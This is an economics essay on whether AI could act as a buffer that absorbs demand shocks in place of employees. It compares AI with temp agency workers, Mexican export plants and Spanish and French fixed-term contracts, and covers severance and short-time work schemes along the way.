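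Economists usually describe such cases with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much the ratio of AI to employees changes when their relative price changes by 1%. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labor markets in developing economies, uses values from 0.8 to 1.6. If AI becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages, firms raise the ratio of AI to employees by about 8% at the lower value and 16% at the higher one. In the model, cheaper AI raises the demand for labor when the elasticity is below 1 and tends to replace workers when it is above 1. The range rests on indirect evidence, since nobody has directly estimated the elasticity for AI in Latin America, the paper's region. An estimate would also need to cover short periods, which matter more for a buffer, because a firm that can replace a department with AI over three years may be unable to swap the two within a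 quarter.

AI and employees can also be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more productive. Montes de Oca (2026), in *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity*, modeled a software company that divides a fixed budget between engineers and AI tokens. Its output is

Q = A N^(α+β) T^β e^(−λT),

where N is the number of engineers and T is the number of tokens per engineer each month. A stands for the general efficiency of the company, and α and β for how strongly output responds to labor and to tokens. The last factor represents the burden of reviewing what the AI produces, which grows with λ. With β = 0.4 and λ = 0.008 per million tokens, output peaks at β / λ, or 50 million tokens per engineer. Beyond that point, engineers spend so much time on review that the company produces less. Below it, each additional engineer makes the tokens more useful.

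A company like this does not use AI as a buffer. If its token bills are predictable, the model's equations imply that the best number of tokens per engineer does not depend on its budget, so a company that has to cut its budget by 10% should cut engineers and tokens by 10% each. The model leaves out hiring and firing costs. With those costs, the company might cut tokens first, but its engineers would then get less done, so AI would absorb much less of the slump than it does when it can replace engineers.

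Montes de Oca's main result is that when engineers' token use becomes more erratic, a company does best with fewer engineers and more tokens for each, even though the two are complements in production. Token use varies a lot from month to month, so the company needs a reserve, and each additional engineer adds to it. If each engineer's monthly bill has a standard deviation of $2,000, a team of 25 needs about $16,000 in reserve to keep the risk of exceeding the budget at 5%. The result reverses if engineers who use more tokens also have proportionally more variable bills. It is unclear which assumption is closer to reality, but either way, labor that a firm can adjust at once may be hard to budget for.

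Two kinds of labor can be complements within each firm and still be substitutes across the economy. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), each firm needs a fixed ratio of people who manage AI to people who do tasks by hand, but firms differ in how well they use the same AI, so the economy as a whole can substitute one kind of labor for the other. Employees may be safe from replacement by their own firm's AI but still lose their jobs to a competitor that uses AI better.

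Early evidence from Europe is compatible with AI complementing employees. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, estimated the effects of AI adoption on European firms. According to OODA Loop's *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe*, the data cover more than 12,000 firms, and adoption raised labor productivity by 4% on average without reducing employment in the short run. The paper came out in January 2026, so its data mostly reflect weaker systems than firms can buy now. It also measured the average effect of adoption, which does not show whether firms cut AI or employees first when sales fall.

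### Supervisors, setup costs and know-how

AI can handle a surge in orders only if the firm has enough people to supervise it. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), AI relieves an overloaded team only if tasks need less human attention on average with AI than without it, and enough of them go through the AI. Suppose 100 tasks arrive each week, each takes a person 30 minutes, and the team has 40 hours. The work takes 50 hours, so the backlog grows. If a task done with AI needs only 20 minutes of human attention, including the repair of failed attempts, the team has to send more than 60% of its tasks through AI to keep up. If it needs 26 minutes, the backlog grows even when every task goes through AI, however quickly the AI produces a first draft.

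Supervision also changes the size of the core staff. Suppose each unit of AI work takes up 0.2 units of an employee's time. The firm then has to buy 1.25 units of AI to gain one unit of extra output, because some employees stop their own work to supervise. At an AI price of 105, each extra unit of output costs 131, and the core staff rises from 82 to 90. The price at which AI replaces employees falls from 100 to 80. Below 80, the firm keeps only supervisors, and it needs 24 of them in the best quarters and 16 in the worst. Because this number varies with sales, supervisors too depend on hiring and firing costs to protect their jobs.

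Better AI may reduce the number of people on a project, but a firm's need for human labor may still depend on its sales. In the model of *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), the best team size for a project falls from 100 people to 18 when AI makes routine work ten times faster, but total human effort still grows in proportion to the amount of work. A firm with half as many projects would therefore need about half as much human effort.

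Setup costs determine which firms can use AI as a buffer. In the core-staff example, lowering the price of flexible labor from 200 to 125 saves the firm 600 a quarter. If connecting AI to its systems costs 6,000, the investment takes two and a half years to pay off. If demand varied only between 95 and 105, the firm would save 150 a quarter and the payoff would take ten years. Firms with volatile demand therefore have the most to gain, as do large firms, which can spread the setup cost over more work. A firm that has not set up AI before a recession begins has no AI to cut, so its employees bear the whole adjustment.

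A firm with a smaller core staff can also lose knowledge. *Volume Flexibility in Services* examined two years of data from 445 stores of a large retailer. Sales and profit rose with the share of temporary or part-time workers up to a point and then fell. One plausible reason is that such workers know less about the products and the customers. AI systems keep their instructions through a slump, but they still depend on employees who know the unusual cases and junior staff who will learn them. If that knowledge makes each employee worth an extra 10 a quarter, the core staff at an AI price of 105 rises from 82 to 86. But the benefit arrives years later and is hard to measure, so a firm under pressure to cut costs may ignore it.

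### Severance pay and the next vacancy

Higher severance pay protects people who already have jobs, but it can make AI more attractive when the firm next has a vacancy. Suppose booms and slumps each last four quarters on average. Keeping the worker who yields 85 through a slump costs the firm 60, or 15 for each good quarter, which is the flexibility premium calculated earlier. Without severance, the firm would dismiss the worker and spend 40 on rehiring, so the premium would be only 10. The table also includes a worker who yields 70 in a slump, and leaves out the cost of the first hire for workers the firm keeps.

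| Severance | Premium, worker who yields 85 in a slump | Premium, worker who yields 70 in a slump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 80 | 15 | 30 |

Once severance is high enough that the firm would keep a worker through a slump, raising it further has no effect. That threshold is 20 for the first worker and 80 for the second. With severance at 80, the second worker earns the firm nothing over the cycle, so the firm would prefer AI at any price below 130. Hiring prospects suffer most for workers whose output falls most in a slump.

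In Fofanah's simulation of a market with 300 job seekers, AI priced at 70% of the wage reduced human employment by 12.2 jobs. When firing costs were high enough to prevent every dismissal, the loss fell to 5.0 jobs, all from AI filling vacancies. This probably overstates how well firing costs protect employment, because the simulated firms ignore them when deciding whom to hire.

Evidence from earlier technology partly supports the idea that dismissal rules encourage automation. Presidente studied 18 sectors in 14 countries from 1993 to 2013 and found that stricter rules went with more robots per employee, especially in sectors with volatile output. After Finland tightened its rules in 2001, robot use in its most volatile sectors grew faster than in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which made no such change. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*,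 examined European reforms that made temporary workers easier to dismiss. Among innovative firms, the share that specialized in improving their production processes, often to cut labor costs, fell by 35%, suggesting that firms have less reason to seek flexibility from technology when they can get it from temporary workers.

Other studies found the opposite relation. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2023) studied nineteen Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found fewer robots where employees had stronger legal protection. They suggested that firing costs make investing in robots riskier. The European Commission's *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) reports a similar relation for AI, particularly in large established firms. Its explanation is that adopting AI often means reorganizing the workforce, which is expensive where dismissing employees is expensive.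 The relation was weaker for digital tools that firms can add piece by piece.

These findings may be less contradictory than they look. Firing costs discourage a firm from using AI if it has to dismiss people first, but encourage it to use AI for work it has not yet given to anyone. Studies of total adoption combine both effects. So far, the discouraging effect seems to be stronger for AI, but it may weaken as employees quit and as firms grow and start new lines of work.

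Stricter job protection seems to make employment steadier but lower. The University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026) summarizes a study by Matjaž Koman and colleagues, who used 164,048 yearly observations of firms in OECD countries. Where protection became stricter, employment responded less to changes in output, but firms also employed fewer people and invested more in other assets. This matches the core-staff model, although the study does not separate AI from other investment.

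### Paying firms to reduce hours instead of jobs

Short-time work is a public scheme that pays part of employees' lost wages when a firm temporarily cuts their hours. In Germany, the employment agency replaces 60% of the lost net wage, or 67% for employees with children (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2024, *Short-Time Work Extensions*). A firm normally qualifies only if the reduction is temporary and at least a third of its employees each lose at least 10% of their hours.

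Unlike severance, short-time work lowers the flexibility premium. If the firm can cut the first worker's hours by half in a bad quarter, its loss and the premium both fall from 15 to 7.5. If it can cut the hours to zero, it loses nothing and has no reason to pay more for AI than for an employee. The scheme uses public money to give firms some of the flexibility with employees that they have with AI. Whether that is worth the money depends on how many of the supported jobs would have disappeared without the scheme.

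Short-time work subsidies work best in firms in serious trouble. Cahuc, Kramarz and Nevoux (2021), in *The heterogeneous impact of short-time work*, compared French firms that suffered similar shocks in 2009 but had different chances of being approved for the scheme. In the fifth of firms with the worst outlook, it saved 0.6 jobs for each additional worker enrolled. It had no detectable effect on employment in the other firms, which reduced hours for people whose jobs were not at risk. Each job saved cost 7% of a year's labor costs in the hardest-hit firms, but 45% once subsidies to the other firms are counted.

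*Subsidising labour hoarding in recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2019) found that Italy's subsidy scheme reduced hours per employee by 40% and raised the number of employees by 40% in the firms that used it. The effect disappeared soon after the subsidy ended. Two years later, the workers were no more likely to have a job than similar workers who had been laid off. Many of the firms had been unproductive before the recession, and the scheme slowed hiring at other firms nearby. The published version, *Subsidizing labour hoarding in recessions* (Landais and Giupponi, 2022), concluded that this harm is significant when the shock lasts.

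Brinkmann and colleagues found even less benefit from a 2012 German reform that raised the subsidy's maximum duration from 6 to 12 months. A year after entering the scheme, workers at firms with the extension were 2.8 percentage points more likely to still work there, a difference within the margin of error. Wages grew up to 5.9 percentage points more slowly at firms without the extension, so lower pay seems to have saved jobs there instead. The study measures the effect of extending the subsidy, so it provides little evidence about the value of the first six months.

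The results from other countries and from the pandemic are also mixed:

- In Belgium, Bermúdez-Barrezueta, Cockx and Bijnens (2025), in *The Impact of Short-Time Work during the Great Recession*, found no significant gain in employment for the average firm. Small manufacturers, which are more likely to run short of cash, did keep more people.
- In Germany, Kagerl (2024), in *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work*, found 3% to 4% higher employment in firms using the scheme during the pandemic, but the difference vanished quickly after they left it. The scheme may have saved up to half a million jobs in 2020, while supporting millions.
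- In Austria, Angel, Böhs and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of COVID-19 Short-time Work*, concluded that a third of the subsidized jobs would have survived anyway.

Short-time work therefore seems to help most when a shock is deep and brief and the firm could not afford to keep its staff without support. It is a poor remedy if the firm has found during the slump that AI can do the job more cheaply, since the job will disappear when the subsidy ends. Firms could also send employees home at public expense while AI continues their work. German firms already have to exhaust other measures, such as using up the overtime saved in working-time accounts, before they can claim the subsidy. A government could also require firms to cut their use of AI for similar work first.

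## Temporary agency workers and offshore plants as earlier shock absorbers

Before AI, US firms could already drop temps from staffing agencies and workers at assembly plants in Mexico without dismissing their own employees. Both groups lost a large share of their jobs in recessions. It is less clear whether this made core employees' jobs safer.

### How an agency contract removes firing costs

A temp works at the client's site, usually under the client's supervisors, but is legally the agency's employee. The agency pays the wages, any benefits, and the contributions for unemployment insurance and workers' compensation, as Houseman and Heinrich (2015), in *Temporary Help Employment in Recession and Recovery*, explain. The client owes the worker nothing when the assignment ends. (Many European firms instead hire temporary staff directly, on fixed-term contracts.)

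A client firm pays almost nothing to hire or dismiss a temp, so the band of inaction, in which a firm does neither, almost disappears. The client orders a temp as soon as the work is worth the agency's fee and ends the assignment when it no longer is.

A temp agency's fee includes its costs of recruiting and replacing people. Multinational Monitor (1996) put the typical markup at 40% to 60%, so a temp who earned $7 an hour cost the client $10 or $11. Only part of the markup is a premium for flexibility, because a client that hired an employee directly would also have to pay for recruiting, payroll taxes and perhaps benefits. If those costs came to $2 an hour, the employee would cost $9 and the premium would be $1 or $2, which is 11% to 22% of the employee's cost.

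Temps rose from 0.46% of US workers in 1980 to 1.87% in the late 1990s, according to the Cato Institute's *Temps and the Labor Market*. *The Growth of Temporary Services Work* (Segal and Sullivan, 1997) found that temps were no longer overwhelmingly women or office workers. Manufacturers had become major customers. Between 1990 and 2000, the blue-collar share of jobs in staffing services rose from 28% to 47%. This made the industry more sensitive to recessions, because factory orders fall sharply in them.

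### A small share of jobs and a large share of job losses

Houseman and Heinrich compared temp jobs with all US jobs outside farming, using yearly averages.

| Period | Change in all jobs | Change in temp jobs | Temps' share of net job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 to 1991 | −1.0% | −2.8% | 2.9% |
| 2000 to 2002 | −1.1% | −16.7% | 24.3% |
| 2007 to 2009 | −4.9% | −29.8% | 11.4% |

Temps held about 2% of jobs before each of the last two recessions. In the milder one, they accounted for about a quarter of the job losses. In the severe one, agencies cut a much larger part of their workforce, but temps made up a smaller share of the losses because so many other people lost their jobs. For every 100 jobs in 2007, the economy lost about 0.6 temp jobs and 4.3 others. Cutting every temp job would have covered only about 2 of those 4.9 lost jobs. A temp workforce of this size can absorb a good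 part of the job losses in a mild recession, but not in a severe one.

In manufacturing, the buffer is larger. By 1997, temps made up close to 4% of the people working in US factories. Bureau of Labor Statistics research shows that the ratio of temps to factories' own employees fell in the 2007 to 2009 recession and rose in the expansion that followed. Susan Houseman told IndustryWeek's *Workforce* that agency staffing smooths out some of manufacturers' employment swings. If a factory with 96 employees and 4 temps needs only 95 people, it can drop the temps and dismiss one employee, whereas a factory with 100 employees and no temps would have to dismiss five.

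Temps also accounted for a large share of the early recovery. They made up 89% of the net rise in jobs between 2009 and 2011, but this figure exaggerates their importance because total employment was still falling in early 2010, which kept the net rise very small. From June 2009 to the end of 2014, they made up 13.1% of the net rise.

Houseman and Heinrich also studied records of more than 1.8 million assignments from one large staffing company for 2007 to 2011. In light industrial work, mostly for manufacturers, the assignments clients planned in 2009 were about 11% shorter than in 2007, after adjusting for differences in jobs and workers. Actual assignments were no shorter, because clients extended them. Clients also hired fewer temps permanently in 2008 and 2009, even though fewer temps were quitting or losing assignments for lateness and absence. Houseman and Heinrich thought clients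 were probably too uncertain to take on permanent staff, though they may instead have become more selective.

This evidence comes from a single company, but it suggests a drawback to using temps as a buffer. A firm that can extend a temp's assignment month by month has less reason to fill a permanent post early in a recovery. Temps may therefore protect core staff in a slump but delay permanent hiring afterwards.

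### Why forecasters watch temp jobs

Temp employment often turns before total employment. The Economic Policy Institute, a US research organization, notes that temp employment began to fall in the autumn of 2006, more than a year before total employment. Agencies lost over 900,000 jobs between the summers of 2006 and 2009. By the end of that year they were adding jobs at a solid pace again, a few months before total employment stopped falling.

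Firms adjust the number of temps before the number of employees because temps cost less to add and drop. When a firm's orders weaken, it can drop its temps at once and wait to see whether it also needs to dismiss employees. If orders return, it has lost little. In a recovery, the firm can bring in temps before it is confident enough to pay for recruiting and training employees.

Because temps cost little to drop, clients cut them in response to shocks that would not lead them to dismiss an employee, so a fall in temp employment can falsely signal a recession. Temp employment fell for more than two years after early 2022, for example, without a recession.

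### Testing whether temps protect the core staff

Management writers of the 1980s and 1990s argued that firms could protect employees with hard-to-replace skills by concentrating job cuts on contingent workers, an idea known as the core-periphery hypothesis. A well-known teaching case described how the computer maker Hewlett-Packard adjusted the amount of work it outsourced in order to keep its own employment stable.

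Cappelli and Neumark, in *External Churning and Internal Flexibility*, published in 2004, tested the hypothesis on 1,836 US workplaces. They used a Census Bureau telephone survey from August 1997, which covered private businesses with at least 20 employees. Managers reported what percentage of their permanent workforce had been fired or laid off in the past year, and whether they used any contract, leased or agency workers. About 42% did. The test was a regression of the form

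turnover = α + βC + controls + error,

where turnover is the share of permanent staff whom the employer dismissed, and C is 1 if the workplace used contingent workers and 0 if it did not. If contingent workers shield the core staff, β should be negative.

In a simple comparison, the dismissal rate was 0.7 percentage points higher at workplaces with contingent workers, a difference within the margin of error. After Cappelli and Neumark allowed for industry, size, pay, union coverage, recent growth and many other characteristics, the gap widened to about 2.6 points (2.0 in manufacturing and 3.2 elsewhere). These gaps are large relative to average dismissal rates, which ranged from 2.2% a year in utilities to 11.7% in transportation equipment.

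The result does not show that using temps causes dismissals, because firms with unstable sales have more reason both to use temps and to dismiss employees. Suppose a stable firm without temps dismisses 2% of its staff each year, while an unstable firm with temps dismisses 5% but would have dismissed 8% without them. Using temps saved jobs at the unstable firm, but comparing the two firms would suggest that temps increase dismissals. Cappelli and Neumark controlled for whether each workplace had recently grown or shrunk, which removes only part of this problem. They warned against reading the estimates as causal.

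The survey has two other weaknesses as a test of the buffer. It recorded whether a workplace used contingent workers but not how many, and other surveys found that agency temps made up less than 1% of the workforce at most workplaces that used them. It also took place during a strong expansion, when few firms needed a buffer. A better test would follow the same firms into a recession and compare those that entered it with many temps to those that entered it with few.

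Protecting the core staff may not be a common aim either. In an earlier US survey that Cappelli and Neumark cite, employers rarely gave it as a reason for using temps or subcontractors. Cappelli and Neumark's own results suggest that manufacturers had another way to keep employment stable. Factories with more employees in self-managed teams had fewer dismissals, possibly because people who can do several jobs are easier to move when demand changes. A firm's use of temps therefore doesn't show that its permanent jobs are safe, though temps may still have saved some of those jobs in recessions.

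### Export plants in Mexico

Maquiladoras are plants in Mexico that assemble imported parts and export the finished products, mostly to the United States. A US company may own the plant or buy from an independent one. *Offshoring and Volatility* (Bergin, Feenstra and Hanson, 2009) found that employment in these plants was about twice as volatile as in the same US industries. Volatility here is the typical deviation from trend in the monthly number of production workers from 1996 to 2005.

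| Industry | Mexican export plants | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparel | 4.5% | 1.9% | 2.4 |
| Electrical machinery | 4.3% | 1.7% | 2.6 |
| Computers and electronics | 6.0% | 2.8% | 2.1 |
| Transport equipment | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1 |

The average ratio was 2.3. Employment in Mexican manufacturing as a whole was slightly steadier than in US manufacturing, so Mexico's economy does not explain the difference. Industry size may explain some of it, because a small industry has fewer plants to offset each other's shocks. But when Bergin and colleagues compared the plants with the same industries in California and Texas, which are closer in size, the average ratio was still 2.0 for California and 1.7 for Texas.

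Weak job protection cannot explain the difference either. Among 85 countries ranked by how strict their dismissal rules were, Mexico tied for the strictest and the United States was the fifth most lenient. Strict rules did little to steady these jobs, perhaps because a US company can stop ordering from a plant without having to dismiss the workers itself. Plants opening and closing accounted for between a third and a half of the adjustment in employment.

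Bergin, Feenstra and Hanson (2011), in *Volatility Due to Offshoring*, offered an explanation based on wages. In their model, US firms can make each of many products in either country. Mexican wages are an eighth of US wages, so Mexico is the cheaper place to make a product if it takes less than eight times as many hours of work there. The dividing line is the product for which

a / a* = W* / W,

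where a and a* are the hours needed to make one unit in the United States and in Mexico, and W and W* are the two wages. In a US boom, US wages rise. If they rise by 2% relative to Mexican wages, the limit moves from 8 times as many hours to 8.16, and firms move a few more products to Mexico. In a slump, they bring some back.

Small moves of this kind have a large effect in Mexico because it does only about 6% of the work in the model. Suppose total spending on these products rises by 2% in a boom, while Mexico's share rises from 6% to 6.3%. Ignoring the direct effect of higher wages, employment rises by about 7% in Mexico but only 1.7% in the United States. In a slump of the same size, Mexico loses about 7% of its jobs making these products, and the United States loses 1.7%.

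The simulations also show what happens if firms cannot move products between the countries. The table gives the typical deviation of employment from trend.

| Version of the model | Mexican offshoring industries | Same US industries | All US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms can move products | 5.18% | 0.99% | 1.13% |
| Firms cannot move products | 1.72% | 1.14% | 1.15% |
| Firms can move products, and Mexico makes half of them | 2.01% | 0.65% | 1.11% |

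Moving products back and forth between the US and Mexico triples employment volatility in Mexico. It reduces volatility in the same US industries by 13% and hardly affects total US employment. If Mexico makes half the products, the remaining US jobs become much steadier, but there are far fewer of them. As with temps, a small buffer workforce can go through very large swings in employment and still give the core staff little protection.

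The evidence for this mechanism is fairly good, though not conclusive. The number of product types crossing the border at Laredo, El Paso and San Diego varied by 3.6% around its trend, close to the 3.7% in the model, but it was only weakly correlated with employment in these industries. The model also produces only about half of the volatility seen in the US industries, so other shocks must matter a great deal.

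Coronado (2011), in *Offshoring and Volatility*, extended the comparison to eight industries over 1990 to 2006 and found an even larger gap. Coronado concluded that the plants cushion US manufacturing, but greater volatility in Mexico does not by itself show that US jobs became steadier. The only direct estimate of that effect comes from the simulations. Coronado found that employment in the two countries' industries tended to move in opposite directions, whereas Bergin and colleagues found that it moved together. The longer period includes the peso's collapse in 1994 and 1995, which made Mexican labor cheaper for US firms and may explain part of the disagreement.

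### Whether AI would remain a buffer

Agencies have to pay temps roughly what other employers pay for similar work and add a markup, so temps are seldom much cheaper than employees unless the client saves on benefits. This probably helps explain why their share of US jobs barely grew, from 2.0% in 2000 to 2.1% in 2014. Mexican labor was far cheaper than US labor, and employment in Mexico's export plants grew from 120,000 in 1980 to 1.2 million in 2006. The price of AI, like that of labor in those plants, does not depend directly on the wages of the people who would otherwise do the work, so AI is more likely than temps to grow from a buffer into a permanent replacement.

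The earlier calculation, in which AI served as a buffer only while it cost more than an employee, treated all work as the same. If tasks differ, as in the offshoring model, a firm will use AI permanently where it is much cheaper and people where AI does the work badly. Only tasks for which the two cost about the same will move back and forth. Suppose that for one such task AI costs 100, while an employee costs 102 in a boom and 98 in a slump. The firm uses AI in the boom and an employee in the slump, which steadies human employment. But if the price of AI falls to 90 before the slump begins, the task stays with AI. When AI is quickly getting cheaper, work may move to it in booms and not move back.

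AI could also replace temps as the buffer. Suppose AI had been doing all the temps' work in 2007 and the temps had found no other jobs. People would have held 98 of every 100 jobs, and the recession would have eliminated 4.3 of those 98, a loss of 4.4% instead of 4.9%. Human employment would have been slightly steadier but lower throughout, with about 94 jobs at the bottom of the recession instead of 95.

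### Lost income and the route to a permanent job

When a firm drops a temp, a household loses income and spends less, which reduces sales at other firms. The median wage in the staffing company's records was $10 an hour. At full-time hours, the 900,000 temp jobs lost by the summer of 2009 would have paid about $18 billion a year, though unemployment benefits will have replaced some of this. Switching off AI systems reduces the income of the companies that supply them, but it should do less immediate harm to consumer spending because AI systems have no households to support. When a US company cuts orders to a Mexican plant, most of the lost wages are in Mexico, so the effect on the US economy is more like that of switching off AI than that of dropping temps.

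Temps can also become permanent staff. According to Segal and Sullivan, temps are more prone to unemployment than permanent workers, but few are still temps a year later and most move to permanent jobs, often with other employers. In the staffing company's records, almost 14% of temps got a job with a client over five years. Even when the client had asked for a trial before a possible hire, only 28% of assignments led to a hire. If AI does the extra work in busy periods, people lose this way of proving themselves to an employer. The firm tries out the AI instead, and if that goes well, there may be no vacancy to fill.

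Agencies have to keep finding people, which limits how quickly they can expand. More than 30% of the assignments ended early because the temp quit or the client was dissatisfied, rising to over 40% in factory and call-center work. Recruitment is hardest in a boom, when people have other offers, and easiest in a recession. AI suppliers do not face this limit, although they may run short of compute. In a boom, firms that once had to raise pay to attract temps could use AI instead, so human employment and wages might rise less.

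AI would also be harder to see in official statistics than either earlier buffer. Government surveys count temps under the staffing industry rather than the factories where they work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that official figures therefore understated manufacturing productivity growth in the 2007 to 2009 recession and overstated it in the recovery. AI does not appear in employment figures at all. In the earlier example, a firm keeps 82 employees and leaves the rest of its work to AI. If demand falls from 120 workers' worth of labor to 90, the firm cuts its AI use and keeps all 82 people fully busy. Its output per employee still falls by 25%, which would look like labor hoarding in the official data.

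## Fixed-term contracts in Spain and France, and the volatility of unemployment

US agency temps are too few to have much effect on total employment. In Spain, about a third of employees had temporary contracts before the 2008 financial crisis, enough for their job losses to move the national unemployment rate. Spain is therefore a better test of what happens when firms can cheaply drop a large share of their workers.

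Spain's temporary workforce grew out of a two-tier reform, in which a government keeps strong protection for permanent employees but lets firms hire new workers on temporary contracts that end at little or no cost. Governments chose such reforms largely because permanent employees opposed any cut in their own protection. Spain adopted its reform in 1984, when its unemployment rate was about 21%. France had introduced fixed-term contracts in 1979, but with tighter limits on when firms could use them.

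### A temporary rise in employment

Two-tier reforms tend to raise employment at first, which Boeri and Garibaldi (2007) called the honeymoon effect in *Two Tier Reforms of Employment Protection*. Suppose a firm wants 100 workers in good times and 60 in bad times, and the two are equally common. In their model, if the firm can hire only permanent staff and can never dismiss them, it does best with 80 workers throughout.

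Once temporary contracts become legal, the firm adds 20 temporary workers in good times. In bad times it lets them go but still has its 80 permanent employees. The firm does not replace permanent employees who quit or retire until only 60 are left.

| Stage | Workers in good times | Workers in bad times | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent contracts only | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Just after the reform | 100 | 80 | 90 |
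| After permanent staff have left | 100 | 60 | 80 |

The rise in average employment disappears, but the swings get larger. In their 2005 working paper, Boeri and Garibaldi also simulated a firm whose permanent staff leave at a rate of 0.5% per period. Average employment rose by about 3% after the reform, then fell to about 4% below its starting level. With a rate of 1%, the initial rise was less than 1%, because a firm that loses staff quickly has less reason to hold back from hiring in the first place.

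Spain's record broadly fits this account. Between 1987 and 1995, total employment rose by 852,000 while temporary employment rose by about 2 million, so other jobs fell by almost 1.2 million. In Italy, employment shrank by 0.2% a year before the reforms of the late 1990s and grew by 1.3% a year afterwards. These comparisons are weak evidence, since much else changed in both countries, including Spain's entry into the European Community in 1986. Data on individual Italian firms add some support. Productivity grew more slowly in firms that used more temporary workers, as the model predicts for firms that expand in good times and can't yet shrink in bad ones.

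### Why firms let good temporary workers go

A temporary contract could be a trial that leads to a permanent job. Blanchard and Landier (2002), in *The Perverse Effects of Partial Labour Market Reform*, argued that two-tier reform discourages firms from using it that way. In their model, a firm hires someone into an entry-level job, learns how productive the person is, and then either offers a regular job or lets the person go. It offers the regular job only if

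S ≥ c − c₀,

where S is what the firm and the worker would jointly gain by staying together, c is the firing cost in a regular job, and c₀ is the firing cost in an entry-level job. If c is $12,000 and c₀ is $2,000, the firm will let a worker go even when keeping them would be worth $9,000 to the two sides together. Once the worker has a regular job, the high cost of dismissal strengthens their position in wage negotiations, and the firm wants to avoid this.

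Making temporary contracts cheaper to end therefore has two opposite effects on unemployment. Firms hire more readily, so people find jobs sooner, but firms keep fewer of the people they hire. Suppose 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 10% of the unemployed find one. The unemployment rate settles at 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%. If both rates double, unemployment is still 9.1%, but twice as many people lose and find jobs each month.

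Higher turnover makes unemployment respond faster to a slump, even when it leaves the average rate unchanged. If the chance of finding a job halves in both a low-turnover and a high-turnover market, unemployment heads toward 16.7% in each. After six months, it has reached 11.4% with low turnover and 13.1% with high turnover. Unemployment also falls faster in the high-turnover market once hiring recovers, so in a short recession higher turnover mainly makes the swing larger.

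In their working paper, Blanchard and Landier (2001) simulated a cut in c₀, the cost of dismissing an entry-level worker, from six months of output to two. When many workers had productivity close to the firm's threshold, the chance that an entry-level job would end in dismissal rose from 30% to 80%. The average wait for a regular job rose from two years to nearly six, and total output fell by almost 5%. Unemployment rose at first and then fell slightly.

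French survey data show a similar change for people aged 20 to 24. Between 1983 and 2000, the share of young employees on fixed-term contracts rose from 5% to 46%. Young workers became less likely to move from a fixed-term contract to a regular one, while their chance of becoming or staying unemployed showed no clear trend over the whole period. By one measure, the expected time from unemployment to a regular job rose from 4.0 years in 1990 to 6.0 in 1996, then fell to 4.7 in 2000. Job prospects in France overall were about the best since 1984 in 2000, so a weak economy does not easily explain why young people still waited longer than in 1990. But France changed many other policies for young workers in these years, and Blanchard and Landier presented their evidence as descriptive.

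### France and Spain in the 2008 recession

France and Spain entered the Great Recession with similar unemployment rates, benefits and wage bargaining systems. Unemployment then rose to about 10% in France and 23% in Spain. In *Two-Tier Labour Markets in the Great Recession*, Bentolila, Cahuc and colleagues (2012) estimated how much of Spain's increase came from its rules on permanent and temporary contracts. The figures below are from the working paper, Bentolila and colleagues (2010), which covers the recession up to the end of 2009.

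| | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, end of 2007 | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| Unemployment, end of 2009 | 9.7% | 18.9% |
| Employees on temporary contracts, end of 2007 | 14% | 31% |
| New hires on temporary contracts, as set in the model | 85% | 91% |
| Firing cost of a permanent employee, as set in the model | 1.33 quarters' wages | 2 quarters' wages |
| Construction's share of employment, 2007 | 6.9% | 13.3% |

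Job protection was almost equally strict in the two countries by a standard index, which gave France 3.0 and Spain 3.1 on a scale from 0 to 6. These scores average over permanent and temporary contracts, and the gap in protection between the two was wider in Spain. French law allowed temporary contracts in only nine situations. Spanish law also required a reason, but the authorities hardly checked. Spanish employers lost three out of four court cases over the dismissal of permanent staff. They usually avoided a trial by paying 45 days' wages per year of service upfront, instead of the 20 days due for an economic dismissal.

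The study used a search model, in which unemployed people and vacancies take time to find each other. Most matches start as temporary jobs. When the contract ends, the firm learns how productive the job will be from then on and decides whether to make it permanent. A permanent job can also become less productive later, and the firm then has to pay to end it. If notice periods are ignored, the two thresholds differ by

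ε(c) − ε(d) = (r + μ) × F,

where ε(c) is the productivity at which a firm converts a temporary job, ε(d) is the productivity below which it ends a permanent one, r is the interest rate, μ is the rate at which productivity changes, and F is the firing cost. With the Spanish values (r = 0.01, μ = 0.09 and F equal to two quarters' wages), the difference is 20% of the average wage. A temporary worker therefore has to be considerably more productive to gain a permanent job than a permanent worker has to be to keep one.

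In a slump, this makes many temporary jobs disappear at once. Temporary contracts in the model last a little over three months on average, so a firm that stops renewing them loses more than 80% of its temporary workers within six months without dismissing anyone. Many firms do this at the same time, and few have vacancies for the people who leave. Between the end of 2007 and the end of 2009, Spain lost 1.38 million temporary jobs and 1.33 million jobs overall, so other employment rose slightly. France lost 324,000 temporary jobs and 277,000 overall. In these aggregate figures, temporary workers acted as a buffer for permanent staff in both countries.

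Bentolila and colleagues then simulated the same recession in Spain under French rules. The table shows the rise in unemployment in percentage points. In the rows marked "flexible", benefits and firing costs follow the average wage during the recession, while in the other rows they stay at their earlier level.

| French rules adopted | Rise with Spanish rules | Rise with French rules | Share avoided |
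|---|---|---|---|
| Firing costs and use of temporary contracts | 7.4 | 4.1 | 45% |
| The same, flexible | 7.3 | 5.9 | 20% |
| Firing costs only | 7.4 | 6.1 | 17% |
| The same, flexible | 7.3 | 7.3 | 0% |

They preferred the 45% estimate, partly because real wages fall slightly in the flexible version, whereas they actually rose by 2.5% a year. In the reverse experiment, French unemployment rose by 3.1 percentage points under Spanish rules, instead of 1.2.

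The simulations treat firing costs as money that neither firms nor workers receive, but the Spanish figure comes from the extra severance that firms paid to workers. Lazear's argument about severance implies that lower starting wages could have offset part of that cost, which would make the Spanish gap smaller in practice than in the model.

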